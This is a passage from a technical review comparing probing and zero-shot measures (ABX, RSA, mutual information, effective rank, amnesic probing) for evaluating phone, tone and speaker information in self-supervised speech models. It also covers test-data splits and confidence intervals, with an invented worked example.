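Mutual information is easy to calculate for codes because it only requires counting how often each code occurs with each phoneme. A linear classifier can store those counts as weights, so the two measures should give similar results, and they did. But they are not identical. If four equally common phonemes each had two equally common codes of their own, the classifier would be right every time, but normalized mutual information (NMI) would be 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

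The choice of measure affected which codebook size looked best:

| Measure | Caption model | Reconstruction model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and NMI | Larger codebooks tend to do better | Size makes little difference |
| RSA on whole utterances | Depends on the layer; medium sizes do best after the lowest recurrent layer | Larger codebooks do worse |
| ABX on three-phoneme segments | Weak effect that depends on the layer | Larger codebooks do worse, and the largest is close to the untrained baseline |

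Higy and colleagues attribute much of the difference between RSA and the classifier to information unrelated to phonemes. In the caption model, codes taken after the lowest recurrent layer contain a lot of information about the speaker, and they contain more when the codebook is larger. The classifier can learn that two codes stand for the same vowel in different voices. RSA compares the code sequences directly, so the same sentence spoken by two people seems less similar. For the same reason, untrained networks scored very poorly on RSA, although a classifier could still extract some phoneme information from them.

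The disagreement between ABX and RSA had a different cause. RSA used whole utterances, while ABX used segments of three phonemes. Higy and colleagues therefore repeated RSA on the short segments and correlated both versions with ABX across the trained models:

| Model | ABX and RSA on short segments | ABX and RSA on whole utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Reconstruction | 0.92 | 0.93 |

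For the caption model, the length of the recordings mattered more than the choice between ABX and RSA, possibly because the model was trained on whole captions and handled isolated segments badly. To test this, the researchers gave it whole utterances and cut out the codes for each segment afterwards, but the correlation with whole-utterance RSA was still only 0.14.

The more likely cause is the distance measure. Both methods compared code sequences by the number of edits divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose that X is 17–803–41, A is 22–790–45 and B is 310–655–2. Both distances from X are 3/3 = 1, so the ABX test is a tie, even if codes 17 and 22 stand for almost identical sounds. With 1,024 codes and short segments, most distances are at or near this maximum. Whole utterances contain more codes, so more of them match because the same sounds recur.

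This flaw arises from one way of applying ABX to codes and doesn't necessarily affect ABX on continuous vectors. Higy and colleagues recommend a classifier or NMI for short segments, especially when codebooks differ in size. They also note that the codes matched phonemes only moderately by any measure, with RSA correlations of at most about 0.3 and NMI just above 0.25.

Codes that cover a long stretch of sound cause another difficulty. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) examines Mimi, an audio codec that produces a token every 80 ms. Each token usually includes parts of neighbouring phones, so the paper argues that ABX can't isolate the phoneme being tested. It recommends probing with a probability for every phoneme in each frame instead of a single label. The argument against ABX is strongest when the neighbouring phones differ between test items. In the standard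 ABX test, the items share the same neighbours, which can blur the contrast but don't systematically favour A or B.

### Tone in context

Mandarin speakers start a low tone higher after a syllable that ends high, and listeners compensate for this. They are more likely to hear a syllable halfway between falling Tone 4 and low Tone 3 as Tone 3 after a syllable that ends high, and as Tone 4 after one that ends low. Their responses to the same syllable in isolation lie in between.

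*Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* tested two versions of wav2vec 2.0 for this effect. One was pre-trained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin without transcripts, and the other was also fine-tuned on 178 hours with transcripts. The researchers made about 192,000 syllables in 14 steps from Tone 4 to Tone 3, either alone or after another syllable. Their zero-shot measure for a syllable X was

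similarity to Tone 4 = 1 − d(X, T4) / (d(X, T4) + d(X, T3))

where T4 and T3 are the two ends of the series made from the same recording and d is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. They also trained linear probes to label syllables as Tone 3 or Tone 4 and ran them on the same series.

| Version | Similarity | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | No compensation at any layer | Some effect of the preceding tone |
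| Fine-tuned | Small shifts in later layers, unlike those of listeners | Closest to listeners at layer 8 |
| Either, with isolated syllables | No human-like baseline between the contexts | No human-like response curve at any layer |

The two methods therefore give different results on whether the preceding tone affects the pre-trained model's representation of tone, but both indicate that neither version fully reproduces human perception.

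The researchers attribute the probes' evidence of compensation to supervision, because a probe is trained to distinguish two tones. Supervision can explain how the probe learned which direction in the space matters. But the probe receives only the vector of the target syllable, so its output can depend on the preceding tone only if that vector does. Some influence of context must therefore already have been present in the pre-trained model.

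The similarity measure may have missed this influence because its references shifted along with X. The researchers left out the two ends of each series because these were identical to the references, which implies that the references had the same preceding syllable as X. Suppose Tone 4 is at 0 on some scale, Tone 3 is at 10, and a preceding high tone adds 2 to every syllable. An ambiguous syllable moves from 5 to 7, but the references move to 2 and 12, so the syllable is still halfway between them and its similarity stays at 0.5. A probe with a fixed boundary at 5 would label it Tone 3, as listeners tend to.

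The probes' failure on isolated syllables could come from a mismatch between the training and test data, or from a real difference between the models and people. The researchers trained the probes on syllables taken from whole utterances, so the training vectors contained information about the surrounding speech, but tested them on syllables that the models had processed alone.

### How both results can be correct

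Zaiem and colleagues describe ABX as a kind of low-capacity probing. If recordings with the same label already have similar representations, a simple classifier should be able to tell the labels apart. By this reasoning, a good ABX score predicts a good probe score, but a probe may still do well when the ABX score is bad.

Even a perfect ABX score doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will succeed, however. Take two vowels in two contexts, with these invented vectors:

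| | Context P | Context Q |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Vowel 2 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The standard ABX test compares vowels only within a context. X and A then have the same vector and B is at a distance of 2, so ABX accuracy is 100%. But no straight line separates the vowels across both contexts, so a linear probe can label at most 75% correctly if the four combinations of vowel and context are equally common.

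In the earlier example with 768 numbers, the probe succeeded and ABX nearly failed. Here the reverse happened. Both results are correct in each case because the measures test different things. The probe tests whether one linear rule works for every example, while ABX tests whether examples of the same category are closer together than examples of different categories under the chosen conditions. Higy and colleagues caution against treating one measure as right and the others as flawed. They recommend RSA for testing how closely two representations match overall, and a classifier or NMI for testing whether information can be extracted.

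Some disagreements are more serious. The moving references in the tone study and the ties between code sequences are problems with how researchers set up a measure, and a different reference or distance could remove them.

### Predicting performance on a practical task

Another way to choose a measure is to ask which one predicts performance on a practical task. Algayres and colleagues tested this for ABX and average precision with their task of estimating how often a stretch of speech occurs in a corpus. They found the 2,000 embeddings closest to the stretch and added up

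exp(−β × distance²)

for each of them, where β controls how quickly the contribution falls with distance. A common phrase should have many close neighbours and therefore a high total. They scored the estimates by the share of variation in the true frequencies that they explained, on a logarithmic scale.

ABX predicted the frequency scores better than average precision did, sharing 53% of its variance with them, compared with about a third. Some results, averaged over five datasets, show how much room this leaves for exceptions:

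| Embedding | ABX error | Average precision | Frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on correctly matched pairs | 1.5% | 43.6% | 59.0% |
| Network trained to rebuild spectral features | 4.6% | 13.6% | 59.4% |
| Smoothed samples of the sound | 10.3% | 22.8% | 43.2% |
| Network trained on automatically matched pairs | 7.6% | 11.0% | 13.8% |

The network trained to rebuild its input estimated frequencies as well as the one trained on correct pairs, although its average precision was less than a third as high. ABX also failed to predict some results. The smoothed samples had the highest ABX error in the table but estimated frequencies much better than the network trained on automatically matched pairs. Algayres and colleagues conclude that only large gains on one measure reliably bring gains on another.

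Zaiem and colleagues compared ABX with speech recognition for the nine models on which they had tried different probing heads. They drew 10,000 ABX triples from Buckeye, a corpus of conversational English, and compared the ABX error rates with word error rates on the same corpus. The correlation was 0.67, and they report a rank correlation of 0.48. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.67 runs from about 0 to 0.9.

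They also tested whether distances could identify speakers. This zero-shot test takes only two recordings and accepts them as the same speaker if the distance between them is small enough. Across the nine models, its error rates were almost uncorrelated with those of trained speaker verification (correlation −0.01, rank correlation −0.02). HuBERT Large was the best model on the zero-shot test and the worst with a trained head.

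The paper calculates these correlations for only one of the two heads it used for each task. Its published scores also allow the calculation for the other head:

| Zero-shot test | Trained head | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ABX on phonetic content | Convolutional | 0.48 as reported; 0.37 from the published scores |
| ABX on phonetic content | Recurrent | −0.37 |
| Same speaker or not | ECAPA-TDNN | −0.02 |
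| Same speaker or not | X-vector | 0.43 |

ABX seems to predict recognition moderately well with the convolutional head, but in the wrong direction with the recurrent one. The speaker test looks useless with the ECAPA-TDNN head and moderately useful with the X-vector head. Zaiem and colleagues conclude that headless tests are not an acceptable alternative for benchmarking. But the two recognition heads rank the models differently, so a single trained head is a doubtful standard for judging a zero-shot measure.

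Layer weighting may also explain some of the mismatch. The trained heads learned their own layer weights, but for the zero-shot speaker test, the researchers fixed the weights in advance to favour early layers. A model that stores speaker information in other layers can do badly on this test, even if a trained head can easily extract that information.

### Predictions without any labels

Some measures don't even need labels to build the test. Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, used the effective rank of a model's vectors, which estimates how many directions the vectors really use. They calculated the singular values of the matrix of vectors, which describe how strongly the vectors extend in each direction, and divided them by their total to get shares p. The effective rank is

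exp(−Σ p log p)

Two equal directions give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90% of the total and the other 10%, the result is 1.38.

The researchers trained 30 models that differed only in batch size and in the share of audio hidden during training. Effective rank after 50,000 steps correlated at −0.90 with word error rate after 200,000 steps, so models whose vectors used more directions tended to make fewer errors later. The pre-training loss, which developers normally monitor, correlated with word error rate at only about −0.3.

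That result was for English audiobooks like those used in pre-training. The correlation with the final error rate was in the wrong direction for both Basque (0.16) and speaker verification (0.32). The models' final error rates differed little on these tasks, which makes any ranking hard to predict. Whetten and colleagues also found that better recognition of English went with worse separation between automatically formed clusters. They suggest that neighbouring clusters may reflect efficient use of the space. An effective rank or cluster score can therefore help to monitor training, but it does not show whether a model separates phones.

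Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit in *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*. Rank correlated with performance when they compared encoders at the same layer, but it did not reliably identify the best layer for a task.

### Tasks that depend on distances

Zero-shot measures should be most useful when the application relies on distances between representations. Sun and colleagues give the examples of clustering and comparing utterances, including to give language learners feedback on their pronunciation. A probe might predict stress almost perfectly from a model's representations even if the distances between them barely reflect stress. Such a model would be a poor choice for comparing a learner's recording directly with a native speaker's.

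Spoken language models are another example because they learn from clustered vectors, and clustering may already have removed a distinction that hardly affects distances. Poli, Luthra and colleagues (2025) compared the quality of the clustered units with the language models' scores across several speech models and layers in *SpidR*. They report that ABX and a version of mutual information strongly predicted how well the language models recognised real words, grammatical sentences and coherent stories.

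ABX error can still be a poor guide to how well the same distances work for another task. In the SpidR study's tests on clean audiobooks, HuBERT had a lower within-speaker ABX error than data2vec 2.0 (3.38% against 5.13%), but data2vec 2.0 was better at finding other recordings of the same word, with an average precision of 69.38% against 46.07%. These precisions may understate how well the models can retrieve words, because the study used the layer with the lowest ABX error for each model.

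## Which comparisons does a given claim need?

The choice between probes and zero-shot measures depends on what a study aims to show, because the two can disagree and both be correct. "Layer 8 encodes phones" can mean several things, and each meaning needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the label | The probe against the majority baseline, on new speakers, recordings or words | Whether plain sound features would do as well |
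| Training put it there | The same probe on an untrained copy and on plain sound features | Whether the training had to be on speech |
| Training on this language put it there | A matched model trained on another language, with both models tested on both languages | Other differences between the training recordings |
| It is easy to extract | A linear probe or a code length against the same baselines, plus selectivity if test items recur from training | Whether the model itself extracts it |
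| It is prominent in the space | ABX, RSA or another measure with nothing fitted to the labels, against the same baselines | Whether another distance or set of categories would change the result |
| It is not a by-product of word identity | A probe given the word's identity, with and without the model's vectors, or a probe on vectors with the word's contribution subtracted | Other correlated properties |
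| The model uses it | Removal of the property against removal of as many random directions | Which correlated properties went with it |

A reviewer can find the row in the table for the strongest claim in the abstract and check whether the study made the comparison listed there. If it didn't, the authors can either add the comparison or weaken the claim.

### Claims about training

A claim about training needs both baselines in the second row, because either can be the harder one to beat. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used RSA to compare 27 representations with the acoustic layout of vowels in 15 languages. They measured that layout from the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which vary with tongue position. The median correlation was 0.90 for pre-trained models, 0.85 for plain spectral features and 0.50 for networks with random weights. Pre-training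 therefore seems to add 0.40 over the random networks, but less than 0.05 over the spectral features. Training gave the networks an arrangement of vowels that their random copies lacked, but most of that arrangement was already in the sound.

A claim about one language also needs a test on a second language. If a Dutch model beats an English one by five points on Dutch recordings, it may simply be the better model overall. A win for the English model on English recordings would rule that out.

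De Heer Kloots and colleagues make a narrower claim in their 2026 study of Dutch training checkpoints. Their baseline was a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on non-speech sound, and they acknowledge that they did not test whether the training speech had to be Dutch. For the HuBERT models, the comparison also mixes the effect of training on speech with that of a different training task.

### Claims about by-products

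The same study includes a useful control for its probe of sentence structure, which learns a linear map that makes distances between word vectors match distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. Because words linked in the tree are often neighbours, de Heer Kloots and colleagues also compared the probe's output with a chain that links each word only to the words next to it. By the end of training, the output was closer to the true tree for the speech-trained models and closer to the chain for the non-speech model.

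When a control removes information, the claim determines whether removing too little or too much is the bigger problem. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* subtracted phoneme information and found that words could still be decoded. Removing too much would only have made that result harder to get, so the main danger was removing too little. When a study removes a property to test whether the model uses it, the main danger is removing too much, because any extra damage can be mistaken for evidence of use.

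### Testing whether the model uses a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran this kind of test on BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, altered the vectors to remove the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no new probe could beat the majority baseline. They then passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words.

A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for a majority baseline. Yet deleting this information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%, so word prediction did not seem to depend on it. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property hurt word prediction, although six properties are too few to establish much.

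Deleting any direction from a vector can hurt performance, so the test needs a control that deletes the same number of random directions. The table gives word-prediction accuracy (%) after removing fine-grained part-of-speech information. Accuracy before removal was 94.12%. The last three rows come from *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025).

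| Removal method | Directions | Part of speech removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, original study | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Repeated probes, new run | 765 | 14.6 | 4.86 |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 |

BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so the repeated probes deleted most of the space. In the new run, the random deletions lowered the score more than the targeted ones, which leaves no evidence that BERT used parts of speech. Mean projection deletes one direction per tag, the difference between the average vector for that tag and the average for all the others. LEACE also deletes few directions, and it provably removes everything a linear classifier could use. With either method, removing part-of-speech information lowered the score by over 20 points, while the random control lowered it by less than half a point.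 This is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

A second control adds the true labels back and retrains the word-prediction layer. After mean projection, this raised accuracy to 96.8%, higher than before the removal. The labels and retraining must therefore improve accuracy by themselves, so a full recovery does not prove that the method removed only information about the labels.

For HuBERT, an equivalent test would remove phone information at one layer, run the remaining layers and measure how well the model still predicts the clusters of masked frames. *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026) describes a different intervention on WavLM. The researchers changed single dimensions derived from the model's vectors, turned the result back into sound with a separate network and measured properties such as pitch. This shows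 how each dimension affects the synthesised speech, but it doesn't measure the effect on WavLM's own predictions.

Removing information from a representation tests whether the model needs it. Activation patching, which copies part of a representation from one input into the processing of another, can test whether the information is enough to change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, compares the two and recommends neither over the other. A strong claim that the model uses the information would benefit from both.

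### Matching the measure to the model

Some comparisons are impossible because the model doesn't supply what they require. De Seyssel and Dhekane (2025), in *Which Evaluation for Which Model?*, classify evaluations of speech models by what they measure, what the model must supply and what the procedure requires, such as labels or human raters. For claims about content, the second of these narrows the choice most:

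| What the model supplies | Example | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT | Probes, ABX |
| Discrete units | vq-wav2vec, HuBERT with clustering | ABX on the units, mutual information with phonemes, cluster purity |
| Probabilities of sequences | GSLM, a language model trained on speech units | Spot-the-word, acceptability, choosing the likelier end of a story |
| Generated speech | EnCodec, an audio codec | Sound quality, intelligibility |

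Cluster purity is the share of frames whose phoneme is the most common one for their unit. It rises with the number of units and reaches 100% if every frame has its own unit, so purity comparisons need equal numbers of units.

The classification is less precise about procedures. Its category "fine-tuning required" covers both training a classifier on a frozen model and changing the model's weights, but only the first is probing. De Seyssel and Dhekane also list mutual information and cluster purity among the measures that can be computed without labelled references, but both require a phoneme label for every frame.

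### What to keep apart in training and test data

The test data should be new in whatever respect the claim is meant to generalise. A claim about phones in any voice needs new speakers, and a claim about parts of speech needs new words. De Heer Kloots and colleagues chose a different split for each kind of label:

| Label | Categories | Samples | Kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 37 | 1,850 | The test samples |
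| Syllable | 100 | 2,000 | The test samples |
| Syllable type, such as consonant-vowel | 20 | 2,000 | All samples of the test syllables |
| Word | 250 | 2,500 | The test samples |
| Part of speech | 4 | 600 | All samples of the test words |

A word probe needs the same words in its training and test sets, just as a speaker probe needs the same speakers. For phone probes, the listed constraints allow samples from the same word to appear in both sets, so recognising words could help the probe a little.

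All the samples come from audiobooks read by one man. This prevents differences between voices from acting as a cue, but it leaves other voices untested. A study with several speakers should put all of each speaker's samples in either the training set or the test set.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of systems that recognise emotions in speech, evaluates each system twice with the same settings, once with speakers shared between training and test data and once with new speakers in the test data. The difference in accuracy is the speaker-memorisation gap. A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a system that learned little has little accuracy to lose with new speakers.

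Recordings also need to be split carefully between training and test sets. *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation* (2022) includes a split that holds out all recordings from one date or fieldwork session, which stops a probe from using room acoustics learned in training. In *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) warn against making altered copies of the data, such as versions with added noise, before splitting it, because near-duplicates then end up in both sets.

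Sometimes the recording conditions correlate with the label throughout a dataset, as when a hospital records patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another. Testing on new speakers doesn't solve this problem. Ferrer and colleagues suggest training a classifier on only the silent parts of the audio. If it beats chance, something in the recordings other than speech predicts the label. A chance result is less conclusive, because the correlation might be present only in the parts with speech.

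Speakers' traits can also help a classifier when it is tested on speakers who were not in its training data. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke, 2026) tests whether adding features such as pitch and pauses to a speech recogniser's vectors helps a classifier detect the end of a speaker's turn. Average pitch could help even though it hardly changes during a turn, because people with high voices might take turns differently from people with low voices. As a control, the study shifts the features in time within each recording, which preserves the speaker's average but destroys the timing.

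The classifier's score is how often it ranks a turn-end frame above another frame. Adding pitch and the other cues to plain spectral features raised this score by 0.092. The shift removed 0.091 of that, so almost all of the gain came from timing. Adding the same cues to the recogniser's final layer raised the score by only 0.006, of which 0.0015 came from timing.

### How certain is a score?

If a probe labels n independent test items with accuracy p, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

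p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 10,000 items, the uncertainty is ±1 point at 50% accuracy and ±0.7 points at 84%. One test fold of the Dutch phone data has only 370 samples, so the uncertainty near 50% accuracy would be about ±5 points.

Frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames usually belong to the same phone, and their vectors are computed from much of the same context, so a probe that gets one wrong will often get the next one wrong too. If every phone lasts four frames and the probe always gets all four right or all four wrong, 10,000 frames count as only 2,500 independent items, and the margin of error doubles from ±1 to ±2.

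Some speakers are also harder than others. With m frames per speaker and a correlation r between the probe's success on any two frames from one speaker, the effective number of items is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 20 speakers and 500 frames each, even a correlation of 0.02 between frames from the same speaker makes the 10,000 frames equivalent to about 911 independent ones, and the interval at 50% accuracy widens to ±3.2 points.

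A bootstrap avoids the need to estimate this correlation. Sharon and colleagues drew whole speakers at random with replacement 1,000 times, recalculated the difference between their two classifiers each time, and took the range of the middle 95% of results. Recalculating the difference accounts for both classifiers being tested on the same easy and difficult speakers, which comparing two separate intervals would not.

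Resampling speakers does not show whether another training run would give the same result. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained two models of each type from different random seeds, and different structures emerged in largely the same order in both. But one HuBERT model became unstable after 100,000 steps, and researchers with only that run could have mistaken the instability for a property of HuBERT in general. The untrained baseline's results also depend on its random weights, and creating extra copies with different weights takes little compute.

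The probe also has a seed. Rahul and colleagues used the same seed, samples and splits for all 49 representations of Gemma and for the shuffled-label controls. This makes the comparison between layers fair but doesn't show how much the scores would vary with a different seed.

Choosing a model's best layer biases a comparison with a spectrogram, because a model with 12 layers has 12 chances of a high score and a spectrogram has one. A confidence interval for the best layer's score does not include this bias. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that the bias accounted for 46% of pre-trained models' lead in their comparison. One remedy is to choose the layer on separate data. Sharon and colleagues used half of their data for fitting, a quarter for such choices and a quarter for the reported results, with different speakers in each part.

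The choice of categories can matter even more. Khaous and Wisniewski compared random sets of five English vowels and found that the pre-trained models' lead differed by 0.146 on average between two sets, although the lead was only 0.0545. The number of vowels made no measurable difference. They therefore recommend listing every category and the rule for including recordings, such as a minimum duration.

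### An invented study from start to finish

Suppose that researchers want to know whether pre-training taught a model about phones. They choose a layer on one group of speakers and test it on 10,000 frames from 20 others, with these invented results:

| Measure | Majority or chance | Untrained copy | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy | 12% | 58% | 84% |
| ABX, accuracy | 50% | 72% | 88% |

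The relative error reductions over the majority baseline are

untrained: (0.58 − 0.12) / 0.88 = 0.52

trained: (0.84 − 0.12) / 0.88 = 0.82

To isolate the effect of training, the researchers can use the untrained copy as the baseline:

(0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.62

Training therefore removed 62% of the untrained network's errors. The 26-point gap is far larger than the uncertainty from 20 speakers, but a two-point lead over the neighbouring layer would not be.

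The researchers may conclude that a linear probe can decode phones from this layer and that training made them much easier to decode. The ABX result also shows that phones became more prominent in the ordinary distances between the model's representations.

The results still need a comparison with plain sound features to show that training added phone information that was hard to read from the sound. If a probe on MFCCs scored 50%, the claim would hold. If it scored 80%, the untrained network would have made the phones harder to read, and most of the 26-point gain from training would make up for that loss. The results also don't show that the training had to be on speech or on this language, that the probe doesn't rely on recognising words, or that the model uses phones for its own predictions.

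If ABX had stayed at 72%, the conclusion about decoding would still hold, but the researchers could no longer say that training made phones more prominent. The new information might lie in a few directions that hardly affect distances, as in the comparison of Dutch, English and multilingual models. A clear gain in silhouette scores after LDA and none after PCA would support this explanation.

They should also check the ABX test itself, because a large average vector can distort angles, and differences between speakers can be larger than those between phones. If the result still held after these checks, the model would be better suited to a trained phone classifier than to a system that clusters its vectors.
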